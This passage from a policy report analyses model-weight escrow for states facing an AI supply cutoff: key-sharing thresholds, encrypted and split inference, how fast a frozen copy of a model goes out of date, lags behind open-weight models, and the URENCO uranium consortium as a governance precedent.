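Raising *t*, the number of key shares needed to decrypt the weights, makes a rash release less likely but weakens the guarantee of access. At MacAskill's threshold, a wrongful refusal is 28 times as likely as a wrongful release. That suits a project whose members fear a seizure of power much better than it suits a hospital that has just lost its model.

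The odds in a real cutoff would be worse. If the supplier state and the recipient both held shares, the supplier would certainly refuse and the recipient would certainly agree. The recipient would then need five of the other seven holders, and its chance of failure would rise to about 15 per cent. Those seven also wouldn't decide independently, since a supplier willing to pressure one of them would probably pressure them all.

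Using two thresholds would partly solve this problem. The developer could encrypt the model's key twice, under different joint keys, so that any four states could start the model inside protected hardware but it would take seven to obtain readable weights. Nobody seems to have proposed this for AI, though it needs no new cryptography.

### After the first opening

A split key controls only the first decryption. If six states decrypt the weights on an ordinary server, its operator can copy them, and the states cannot undo this by renewing their key shares or voting again. A permission check in the software would not help for long. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to let people run a model on their own machines only with the owner's consent, and they point out that an attacker who can see the whole program can find the check and delete it.

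States that want a say over continued use must therefore prevent the recipient from ever holding readable weights. Secure multiparty computation does this by giving each state random-looking numbers that add up to the weights. On the 13-hour clock, two states might hold a weight of 9 as 11 and 11. They can add shared numbers without communicating, but to multiply them they have to exchange messages and use up random data prepared in advance. The model works only while enough states take part, so if too many withdraw, it stops at the next word.

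Homomorphic encryption lets a single machine calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. Each state would hold a share of the decryption key, and the states would decrypt each answer together.

Both methods work, but they are far too slow for the models that governments worry about losing. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use one or both. The largest conventional model run with full protection has 13 billion weights, a record unchanged since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. The paper also projects, from published measurements, how long larger models would take to generate one token (a word or part of a word).

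| Method | 70 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, with a dealer preparing random data | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| Three parties | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, mixing both methods | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, 32 questions at once | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Homomorphic encryption, one question | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An unprotected model with 70 billion weights needs tens of milliseconds. The rows are a poor guide to which method is best, because Das and colleagues found that only one pair of the 62 systems had results that could be compared directly. The gap of three to five orders of magnitude is too wide for this problem to matter.

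Even in the fastest row, each token also requires about 58 gigabytes of traffic between the parties and 1.4 terabytes of random data that they can use only once. A 200-token answer would occupy the system for more than six hours and consume 280 terabytes of that data, and whoever prepared the data could end the service by stopping. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) sped up the system behind that row by 24 to 50 per cent on smaller models, but it treats the weights as public by default. Adding more states would slow the system further. In tests on small networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds.

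Homomorphic encryption has improved quickly, but mostly for a different purpose. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) processed a 128-token prompt through a model with 8 billion weights in 241 seconds on one NVIDIA B200 GPU and 43 seconds on eight. The unencrypted model took 0.02 seconds on one GPU, about 12,000 times faster. By November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had reduced the time for a model of the same size to 21.6 seconds on eight workstation GPUs. These times cover processing the prompt, not generating a whole answer.

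In Jayashankar and colleagues' design, the server holds readable weights and only the user's question is secret. A key-splitting scheme needs encrypted weights, which *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) treats as a separate choice. Encrypting the weights would make the computation heavier. Once the first layer has combined a readable question with encrypted weights, its output is encrypted, so every later layer has to multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted weights. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) reports that such multiplication takes substantially more computation. Jayashankar and colleagues also shrank their prepared weights from 112 terabytes to 982 gigabytes by exploiting regular patterns in them, which encryption would presumably destroy.

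Joint decryption of answers could also expose the weights. Homomorphic encryption does not by itself prove which calculation produced a result. A recipient could submit a piece of the encrypted weights as if it were an answer, and the key holders, who see only ciphertext, would help to decrypt it. The holders would need separate proof that each answer was genuine.

### Cutting up the model

Dividing the network itself requires much less computation. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed this method. One party holds the first layer and passes its results to another party, which holds the rest. Neither can run the model alone, and the machines calculate at almost normal speed. For comparison, the paper put the computational overhead of each multiplication at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic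 encryption and 24 times for multiparty computation.

The weakness of splitting a model is that a party can try to retrain the part it lacks. Martic and colleagues measured the difficulty as the amount of training needed to recover the missing part divided by the amount needed to train the whole model, which gives a number between 0 and 1. They wiped single layers from image classifiers and game-playing agents and timed the recovery. Missing layers were harder to recover in the agents than in the classifiers, and which layer was missing mattered more than how many weights it contained. These results set only an upper limit on the protection, because an attacker may find a faster way to retrain.

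Simple splitting also gives every holder a veto, as in the 9-of-9 row of the table of thresholds. The holders can get a 6-of-9 rule by duplicating pieces, but they must divide the model into 126 pieces, one for each possible group of five states, and store each piece with the four states outside that group. Each state would hold 56 pieces, or 44 per cent of the model. Any five states together would lack only one piece of the 126, and retraining to fill so small a gap might well take little compute. With Shamir's method, five shares of a 6-of-9 key reveal nothing about the key.

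In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) addressed the related problem of a participant who collects the pieces of a model one after another. At each boundary between pieces, they multiply the weights on one side by a random matrix and those on the other side by its inverse. The two matrices cancel when the model runs, but new ones are applied regularly, so pieces collected at different times don't fit together, much like old and new key shares. Applying new matrices every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to the running time. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched pieces took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to train it from scratch.

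That is a small overhead for so much protection, but the tests simulated the network on a single machine, with language models of about a billion weights. The method also assumes many participants, mostly honest, each with only a small part of the computing power. Nine governments would not fit that description. If enough of them pooled their pieces at the same moment, they could assemble the model without retraining.

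### Renewing permission in protected hardware

A split model runs fast, but each holder has a readable piece of it. Of the methods that keep readable weights from every participant, only protected hardware is fast enough for large models today. The states send their partial decryptions directly to the protected chips. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) measured an overhead of 0.07 to 0.13 per cent for the chips' attestations and about a minute for a one-time fingerprint of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Those figures exclude the overhead of protected mode itself, which companies already accept to protect models on customers' premises. The drawback is dependence on the chip maker, because a revoked certificate could keep the model locked even if all nine states had voted to open it.

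The states could control continued use by making each permission expire, but every renewal is another chance for the recipient to lose access. Under the odds in the table of thresholds, a 6-of-9 group that must renew its permission every month has a 66 per cent chance of failing to do so at least once a year, if each month's refusals are independent, compared with 8.6 per cent for a group that renews once a year. Frequent renewal lets the states respond quickly to misuse, but a monthly schedule also gives a supplier twelve chances a year to assemble a blocking coalition.

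### Lost shares, coerced holders and false deposits

If decryption requires six of nine key shares, the key is still usable after three shares are lost, but not after four. Each lost share also makes a release easier to block, because it has the same effect as a permanent refusal. After two losses, any two of the seven remaining holders can block a release. Six holders can jointly issue a replacement share without assembling the key, so the main danger is a loss that nobody notices, after a ministry has reorganised or the only official who knew the procedure has retired. A drill every few months, in which each state helps to decrypt a dummy file, would reveal such losses.

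Coercion is harder to detect. A supplier state with a share of its own needs only three other refusals to block a 6-of-9 release, and a holder that gives in can blame a technical fault. To force a release, an attacker would have to coerce six governments or steal their shares. The choice of holders therefore matters as much as their number. All eight other founders on MacAskill's list have defence or intelligence ties to the United States, which makes them acceptable to an American supplier but also easier for it to pressure. States with fewer such ties would resist pressure better, but the supplier would trust them less with its model.

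Six willing holders also need something to decrypt. If the only encrypted copy is in a data centre in Virginia, their agreement achieves nothing.

Splitting the key does not remove the developer's own copy of the weights. The developer had readable weights when it trained the model, and nobody can prove that it deleted them. This is a serious flaw for MacAskill's purpose, because a government that wanted to break away could seize that copy and ignore the other eight shares. But it hardly matters for a guarantee of supply, since a hospital in Frankfurt loses nothing if Anthropic also keeps a copy.

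A greater risk to the recipient is that the supplier never deposits the real model. Encrypted weights look like random data, so nobody would notice a weakened model, or plain noise, until the release. The holders could open the deposit inside protected hardware and give it test questions, but a supplier might deposit a model that did well on the test and badly elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter check for model evaluations, which confirms that the protected hardware runs the same code and weights as the model in use. Applying this check to a deposit would require the supplier to run its live service in protected hardware as well, so that the holders could compare the two fingerprints. If the models in the fingerprinting test stored two bytes per weight, fingerprinting a terabyte of weights at the same speed would take about an hour. The supplier would have to allow the comparison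 again whenever it changed the live model, because an earlier match would not show that the deposit matched the new version.

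## How fast a released model goes out of date

Each time the developer improves its live model, the deposited copy falls further behind, though the same file on the same machines works as well after ten years as on the first day. How much the copy's age matters depends on what the recipient uses it for and what everyone else is using by then.

### What a frozen copy keeps and what it loses

A frozen copy of a model keeps its absolute usefulness, which is the range of tasks it does well enough to be worth running. But it loses relative capability, which is how it compares with the models other people have at the same time.

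Routine administration depends mostly on what a model can do, not on how it compares with newer models. A model that can sort a tax office's post, translate letters and spot missing entries on a form will still be able to do so next year, because these tasks don't get harder when a better model is released. Staff would have to supply new laws and tax rates as documents, since the model's training data wouldn't include them. The newsletter Interconnects observes that costs drop steeply once a freely licensed model can do a given task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that freely licensed models will win a growing share of repetitive work for the same reason.

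In cyber defence, a model that was excellent last year helps less if attackers have this year's. One report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. For six releases, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders have to close such holes before attackers use them. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the English-speaking intelligence alliance, warned in June 2026 that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026) agrees with them that governments can no longer keep these abilities from attackers.

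Commercial competition is similar but slower. A software company that keeps last year's model remains as productive as it was, but a rival with the newest one may deliver sooner and charge less. A government that secured a frozen copy for its ministries could therefore keep public services running while its exporters lost customers.

### Doubling every 3.6 months

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks.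 The best public models had reached a horizon of about 27 hours.

If that pace continues, the newest model's horizon will be 2^(*m*/3.6) times that of a copy frozen *m* months earlier. The table also shows this ratio for METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time and for a hypothetical pace twice as fast as today's.

| Age of the frozen copy | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
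|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 102 |

A copy with a 27-hour horizon would still have a 27-hour horizon after a year. By then the newest model would have a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

Growth in time horizons has not yet slowed, despite forecasts that it would. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figure still implies tenfold growth a year.

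Progress may even speed up, because AI now does part of the research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026 and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A government negotiating a deposit schedule would know less than METR did about its supplier's pace, so tying deposits to the supplier's releases would be safer than tying them to fixed dates.

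### What task length leaves out

A tenfold longer horizon does not make a model ten times as useful. If a tax office's longest task takes a clerk 20 minutes, a model that can work alone for seven weeks may be no better at that task than one that can work alone for a day.

The estimates are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares two Claude models released two and a half months apart, with horizons of about 5 and 12 hours. The newer model's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. A recipient that had kept only the older model might have been barely behind or behind by a factor of 13. METR (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and somewhat less when comparing two models. A twelve-month lag is well outside that error, but a three-month lag, a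 factor of 1.8, is within it, so a recipient might struggle to prove that a three-month-old copy was any worse than the newest model.

How fast a model goes out of date also depends on the type of work. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to see and operate a computer screen. A ministry whose staff work mainly in old desktop programs therefore can't assume that their work follows the software trend. The trend is even harder to apply to tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. An old copy is at little disadvantage on work that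 the newest model also does badly, but Kinniment and colleagues see improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, so that disadvantage may grow.

### What anyone can download

A recipient that loses its supplier can download a free model instead, so a deposited copy is worth the trouble only if it is better than that. In October 2025 the best free models were around three months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Between January and May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index, and in October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured four to seven months for slightly earlier models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

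How far open models appear to trail the frontier depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed by 3.4 months on the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Developers may be training their models towards the public tests, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are in daily use.

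Suppose each deposited model was the best in the world on its release, and free models are *L* months behind the best. If the developer deposits each model *d* months after release, and deposits a new one every *k* months, the deposited copy is better than the best free model for a share (*L* − *d*)/*k* of the time, up to 100 per cent. The table uses an *L* of 4 months for general work and 6.5 months for cybersecurity.

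| Deposit schedule | General work | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year, on release | 33% | 54% |
| Once a year, three months after release | 8% | 29% |
| Every six months, one month after release | 50% | 92% |
| Every three months, one month after release | 100% | 100% |

An annual deposit is therefore not very useful for general work, unless the private tests are more accurate. It is more useful in cybersecurity, but every attacker can also get the free model. Once a deposit is more than about seven months old, a national cyber defence team that relies on it has no advantage over a criminal with a server that can run the free model.

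Free models also have no custodian or release trigger. Lawfare reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and promised borderless access, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, a day later. Even the hypothetical standby escrow would not have restored service until 18 June. The law firm Baker McKenzie now lists a fallback open-weight model among the steps companies might take to guard against losing a supplier.

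An older deposited model can still offer more than a free download. A hospital that has spent months testing its software with one model can switch to a deposited copy of it without starting again, whereas a different model, even a better one, may answer the same request in a different form. Free Chinese models also carry political risk for governments that Washington has warned against joining Chinese AI initiatives. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese models. Anthropic called such a ban unhelpful in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). A free model can be expensive to run, too. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released that month, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they would fill 19 GPUs with 150 gigabytes of memory each, so a single copy would need three eight-GPU servers.

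### If free releases stop

The case against old deposits assumes that developers will keep publishing weights. Most of the leading free models are Chinese, and Beijing has been reconsidering their release. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In a speech nine days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for tighter monitoring of AI.

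Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a compromise in which developers release basic models freely, frontier models face a security review, and the most sensitive models stay in China. They regard China's openness as a response to its shortage of compute. Openness also gives Chinese chip makers a model to design for. On that reading, Beijing would have less reason to stay open if the shortage eased.

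On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit the export of core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It also covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would therefore restrict installed copies, which a recipient worried about a cutoff would prefer, and leave hosted access alone.

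The draft would not end open release by itself. It excludes technology already in the public domain and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* still treats it as a possible turn away from China's long-standing support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, concludes that Beijing isn't stopping open releases but is making clear that it can.

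If Chinese releases stopped, a deposit's value would depend on the best free model from another country. If that model trailed the best closed models by six months, a deposit would be worth having for six months instead of four. If everyone stopped releasing free models, those already published would go out of date at the same rate as the deposit, and whichever was better when releases stopped would stay better.

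Escrow is therefore most valuable when American supply and free Chinese releases end at the same time. This could happen, because both governments cite the same danger. The US Commerce Department issued the June order after a report about a model writing attack code, and China's commerce ministry said its draft was meant partly to stop AI from writing malicious software. One frightening demonstration could prompt both to tighten restrictions within weeks. A recipient that relies on free models as a fallback should at least download each good one as it appears.

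### What decays around the model

The software that runs a model needs security fixes, and a published fix shows attackers where the old version was weak. The Firefox experiment showed that a free model can cheaply exploit that knowledge before users update. An installation cut off from its supplier may never get these fixes, so each one published could leave it more exposed. The model's safeguards also go out of date. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards before restoring it in July, so a copy deposited on its release day in June would still have had the old ones.

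Connected tools fail sooner and more visibly. A model used for office work searches the web, reads databases and fills in calendars through other companies' software, and those companies change their interfaces. If the developer hosts the search tool, the recipient loses it on the first day of a cutoff. Engineers can write substitutes, but a model trained to use one tool may make more mistakes with another. An article in Lawfare argues that open weights are useless without the technology around them, and compares China's AI exports with its earlier telecoms exports. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some control over the telecoms network that the first had built. The comparison is fair for a recipient that bought its entire system from one supplier, but "useless" overstates the problem for one with its own machines and engineers.

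Hardware lasts longer, but replacement chips will eventually be a newer type that the old inference code may not support. The recipient can buy spares early, or have its engineers adapt the code while they can still ask the developer questions.

### Renewal and its weak points

The most direct remedy is a duty to deposit each new model within a set time, perhaps 30 days. The contract has to define "new model" carefully, because if the duty begins only at general release, the developer can avoid it by offering its best system only to selected partners. A better rule would start the deposit period when anyone outside the company gets access.

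Each required deposit gives the supplier another chance to default. If the supplier has a 95 per cent chance of making each deposit, independently of the others, it has a 77 per cent chance of making all five annual deposits over five years, but only a 36 per cent chance of making all 20 quarterly ones.

This sum can mislead if relations break down at a random time, for reasons unrelated to the schedule. In that case, more frequent deposits do no harm and leave the recipient with a fresher copy. Ignoring the delay before each deposit, the last copy would on average be six weeks old under a quarterly schedule, and so behind by a factor of 1.3, or six months old under an annual one, and behind by a factor of 3.2. Frequent renewal is dangerous when each deposit needs a separate decision, such as a new export licence, because an official can refuse or demand something in return each time. A licence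 that covered successor models in advance would remove many of those decisions, though the Commerce Department could still revoke it.

A supplier also loses less by missing a deposit than by cutting off service, because no hospital loses service that night and no foreign minister has to explain it publicly. The supplier can blame a delay in safety testing, perhaps truthfully. *C*, the supplier's loss from breaking its promise, is therefore low at first, while the recipient's loss grows every month. The contract could raise *C* by making a long delay a release trigger, so that a deposit 60 days overdue entitles the recipient to the previous one. The developer would then lose control of an older model by withholding a newer one. It would probably insist on an exception for real safety problems, and the parties would argue about what counts as one.

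Rights to later versions would close some gaps. They could oblige the developer to deliver repairs as well as new models, and bind any company that bought the developer. But someone would still have to hand over each new version, and a court in Frankfurt can't make engineers in San Francisco do so against an American order. Permission to modify the copy avoids this problem because the developer grants it once, at the start. The recipient could then retrain the model on new laws, repair its safeguards and adapt it to new tools without further help. Rio's model suggests that even a city government can build on someone else's weights, though keeping up with the frontier that way would be harder.

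Several states could instead pay for a fallback developer, a larger version of Leicht's proposal to keep a second-rank company in business among close allies. Unlike a deposited model, such a developer need not fall further behind. A frozen copy trails by a factor of 3.2 after six months and 10 after twelve, whereas a developer that stayed six months behind would remain at 3.2. The two would work well together, with the deposit covering the first months after a cutoff and the fallback taking over once the copy was further behind than the fallback. The developer would also employ engineers who could repair the software around the deposited model.

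Staying six months behind the frontier would be expensive, even without trying to build a joint frontier model. The developer could save money by starting from free Chinese or American weights, but it would then depend on the next release. It would also need a steady supply of chips, most of which are designed by American companies. Its sponsors would have to renew its budget every year, even when the foreign supplier was reliable and the fallback looked like a waste of money.

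## Joint ownership on the URENCO model

States that shared a fallback developer would have to decide who would own it, where its machines would be located and which customers it could serve. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands settled such questions for uranium in 1970, when they agreed to set up URENCO. Most reactors need enriched uranium, which centrifuges produce by raising the share of the isotope that splits easily. The three governments wanted a dependable supply of this fuel, and they wanted tight control over the centrifuges because these can also make material for bombs.

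They also wanted to rely less on the United States. It had enriched almost all their reactor fuel and did not let them reprocess it, according to Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch research centre critical of nuclear power.

### Equal shares and a unanimous committee

The founding agreement, the Treaty of Almelo, came into force in July 1971. It entitles each government, or a company it nominates, to an equal share in the joint enterprises (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, supervises the enterprises and makes all its decisions unanimously.

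Under the treaty, URENCO's board runs the company, but the committee makes the political decisions. It decides on safeguards, secrecy, the sites of major plants, changes in the enterprises' make-up, and whether technology, equipment or enriched uranium may leave the three countries. The company must carry out the committee's directives.

Customers in the three countries are much better protected than customers elsewhere. URENCO must use its "best endeavours" to fill every order from a member's territory, even if it needs new capacity. If URENCO lacks the money for that capacity but the member or its companies cover the shortfall, it must fill the order. All three governments must approve exports to customers elsewhere, so any one of them can block such an order. The treaty gives a government no vote on ordinary supply to a fellow member, but a government could still hold up an order too big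 for the existing plants by refusing to approve a site for a new one.

Governments can take a dispute to arbitration unless one of them objects on security grounds. This exception would probably make arbitration useless in a cutoff like the one in June 2026, which the supplier state justified on security grounds.

Members may not exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, and each must offer any new commercial research programme to the joint enterprises before pursuing it alone. After ten years, a member may leave on one year's notice.

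Until 1993, according to Bannink, the plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany were more or less national, and URENCO was their shared sales office. A reorganisation then made URENCO the owner of all three, so that each country had a third of every plant.

Political control makes such a company hard to sell. All three sets of owners were preparing to sell their shares in 2013 (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*). The Dutch wanted the governments to keep the right to approve shareholders, suspend their votes and dismiss directors. Interested buyers objected, and by late 2016 the sale had failed. An AI consortium seeking private money would face the same objection.

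### Sealed machines

In 2003 URENCO moved the design and manufacture of centrifuges into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). The French nuclear company Areva became half-owner of ETC in 2006. The Treaty of Cardiff (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, 2007) set up a second committee, which includes France and decides unanimously, to supervise ETC. Owning shares in ETC gives no right to see its classified information, but URENCO and Areva are entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify they need.

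Plants that use ETC's machines are "black boxes", meaning that the companies that run them have no access to the technology inside, and neither, in principle, do the countries that host them. Hibbs and Rengifo add that this restriction is not always clear-cut. When URENCO built a plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, a few people at the US nuclear regulator and at URENCO's American subsidiary received classified design information because the regulator had to know that the plant was safe.

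A 2011 treaty sets the terms for hosting further enrichment plants in the United States. Under the text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), centrifuge technology brought into the United States may go back only to the European partners. The main duties of secrecy and peaceful use continue after the treaty ends, for as long as the technology remains in the country.

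American law can classify data produced by a foreign-owned plant on American soil, so the Europeans might have been unable to take home measurements of their own machines. Under the treaty, an American reviewer compares the data with a guide to what the owners already know and holds back anything that looks new. A host could make similar claims on the usage logs of a foreign AI model, or on a version that engineers had retrained there, so an AI treaty would have to specify who owned them.

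### The quarrel over Brazil

URENCO's first big export order caused a dispute among the partners. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell a complete nuclear industry to Brazil, a military dictatorship that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Bannink, the Netherlands consented in March 1976 to URENCO's contract to supply the fuel, which required a much larger plant at Almelo. The Dutch then pressed for stricter control of the plutonium that Brazil could extract from the used fuel.

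The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978), a secret briefing since released in part, judged that the Dutch had little leverage because their partners were willing to supply Brazil anyway. The Dutch government gave way in December 1977. In early 1978 parliament approved the larger plant but demanded a firmer agreement on plutonium before URENCO delivered any fuel.

The partners had several ways to press the Dutch. According to the CIA, they could have claimed enormous damages if the Dutch parliament had refused to enlarge Almelo, and some West German businessmen were hoping for an excuse to push the Dutch out and build at Gronau instead. Bannink reports that both governments threatened to end the treaty. The CIA expected them to supply Brazil on their own if the Dutch kept resisting. They could not lawfully have left the treaty before July 1982, the year after deliveries were due to begin,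 so supplying Brazil alone would have meant breaking the treaty's rule on exports.

Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, saw "no need for a veto" because he thought the safeguards adequate, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1978). In March 1978, about 45,000 to 50,000 people marched in Almelo against the expansion.

The Dutch parliament approved the supply in June 1978, and the Netherlands and Brazil exchanged notes on 1 September, published in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, as *Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978). Brazil would store the plutonium under rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If the agency had no such rules in time, Brazil and the three partners would agree on rules of their own. The Dutch ambassador added that they would do this if the agency's rules were not ready two years before reprocessing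 was due. Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies* records that Brazil had already accepted the substitute rules in January, so the months of resistance after that seem to have won little more than the two-year deadline.

The dispute stopped no shipments, because none was due yet. In 1981 URENCO announced that Brazil's uranium would be enriched at Capenhurst in Britain instead of Almelo in the Netherlands. Bannink doesn't explain the switch, but it shows that a consortium with plants in several countries can supply a customer from one when another is reluctant. The order shrank because Brazil ran short of money and its reactors were late.

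This outcome only partly reassures a state that wants guaranteed supply. The Dutch had a formal veto but risked losing their place in the business if they used it. That risk protected Brazil only because two of the three partners badly wanted the sale. A customer that only one partner wanted to serve would not have been protected. The dispute also lasted two and a half years. This did little harm because the reactors were still under construction, but a tax office already running on a shared model could not wait that long.

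### The Khan leak

Sharing also meant one partner's poor security could harm the others. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch firm that did research for URENCO in 1972. He also worked at Almelo, where he copied centrifuge designs. A colleague, Frits Veerman, began warning others in 1974 after seeing secret blueprints at Khan's home. In December 1975 Khan went to Pakistan on holiday and did not come back. The stolen designs helped Pakistan build its bomb, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

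According to Bannink, the Netherlands formally told its partners about Khan on 16 June 1979, three and a half years after he had left and months after German television had broadcast the story. In the meantime, a British company had shipped Pakistan electronic equipment for controlling centrifuges. Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, told Parliament that the Dutch had neither sought the committee's clearance for Khan nor reported that he had gone. The Dutch had also concealed an earlier failure. In December 1968, while the three governments were negotiating, all 70 centrifuges in a Dutch test installation broke apart at once.

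A purely national project can also lose its secrets, and URENCO's partners might have been just as careless if they had developed centrifuges separately. But sharing the project created another problem, because the state that discovered the leak was embarrassed by it and had a reason to hide it from those it endangered. Outside pressure made this worse. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said many years later that the Netherlands had twice let Khan go at the CIA's urging.

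A late warning would do even more damage with AI, because stolen weights run on any suitable computer, while Pakistan needed years and a network of suppliers to turn drawings into working centrifuges. An AI consortium would need a duty to report suspected theft within hours, and inspectors from every member at every site, so that no member had to rely on the host's report.

### An AI consortium on the same plan

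Most parts of URENCO have a plausible counterpart in AI.

| URENCO | AI consortium | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Three countries own equal shares | Members own the chips and data centres through a joint company | The chips still depend on their maker's firmware and certificates |
| Each founding country hosts a plant | Each member hosts enough chips to run the model | Training a new model is easier with the chips in one place |
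| A separate company keeps the centrifuge designs | A development company keeps the weights and training methods, and the data centres run encrypted copies | Regulators in the host country will want to look inside |
| The company must fill members' orders if they cover any shortfall in finance | Members get the inference they ask for and help to pay for extra chips | Extra chips may not be for sale |
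| The committee approves exports to outsiders | The committee approves each outside state, and the company deals with individual customers | One member can refuse |

The rule on members' orders would be the most useful to copy. A state that wanted secure access would do better to join such a consortium than to buy from it, because an outside customer would still need every member's consent.

URENCO's founders already owned the technology they pooled. Each had its own centrifuge programme, and when the Dutch design proved unsatisfactory in 1973, the plant at Almelo switched to a German one. Members of an AI consortium, by contrast, would mostly have to buy chips designed by NVIDIA and subject to American export controls. They could certify how many they needed, as URENCO does with its centrifuge supplier, ETC, but no one would be obliged to supply the chips.

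Enrichment also changes more slowly than AI. URENCO's contracts usually run for ten years or more, and it first made a profit in 1983, 12 years after the treaty took effect. At the present pace, the length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, would grow more than 300-fold in the time it took to settle the Brazil dispute. A committee could govern AI at URENCO's pace only if it approved customers and successor models in advance. A hosted model also stops working for a customer as soon as its operator refuses the next request, whereas a reactor can keep running during a dispute on fuel it has already received.

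### If the host seizes the data centre

The country where the chips are located can send in the police to seize them, whoever legally owns them. The 2011 treaty on American plants has no article on expropriation. Its lasting duties are promises by the host, which would offer little protection if the host decided to break them.

Seized chips would be more useful to a host than seized centrifuges. A host that took over a sealed enrichment plant would have single-purpose machines that only ETC knows how to replace. Chips can run other models, so encrypting the consortium's own model would not protect the hardware. The host might not need to seize anything formally, since it could order the operator to give the host's ministries priority or threaten to cut off the electricity.

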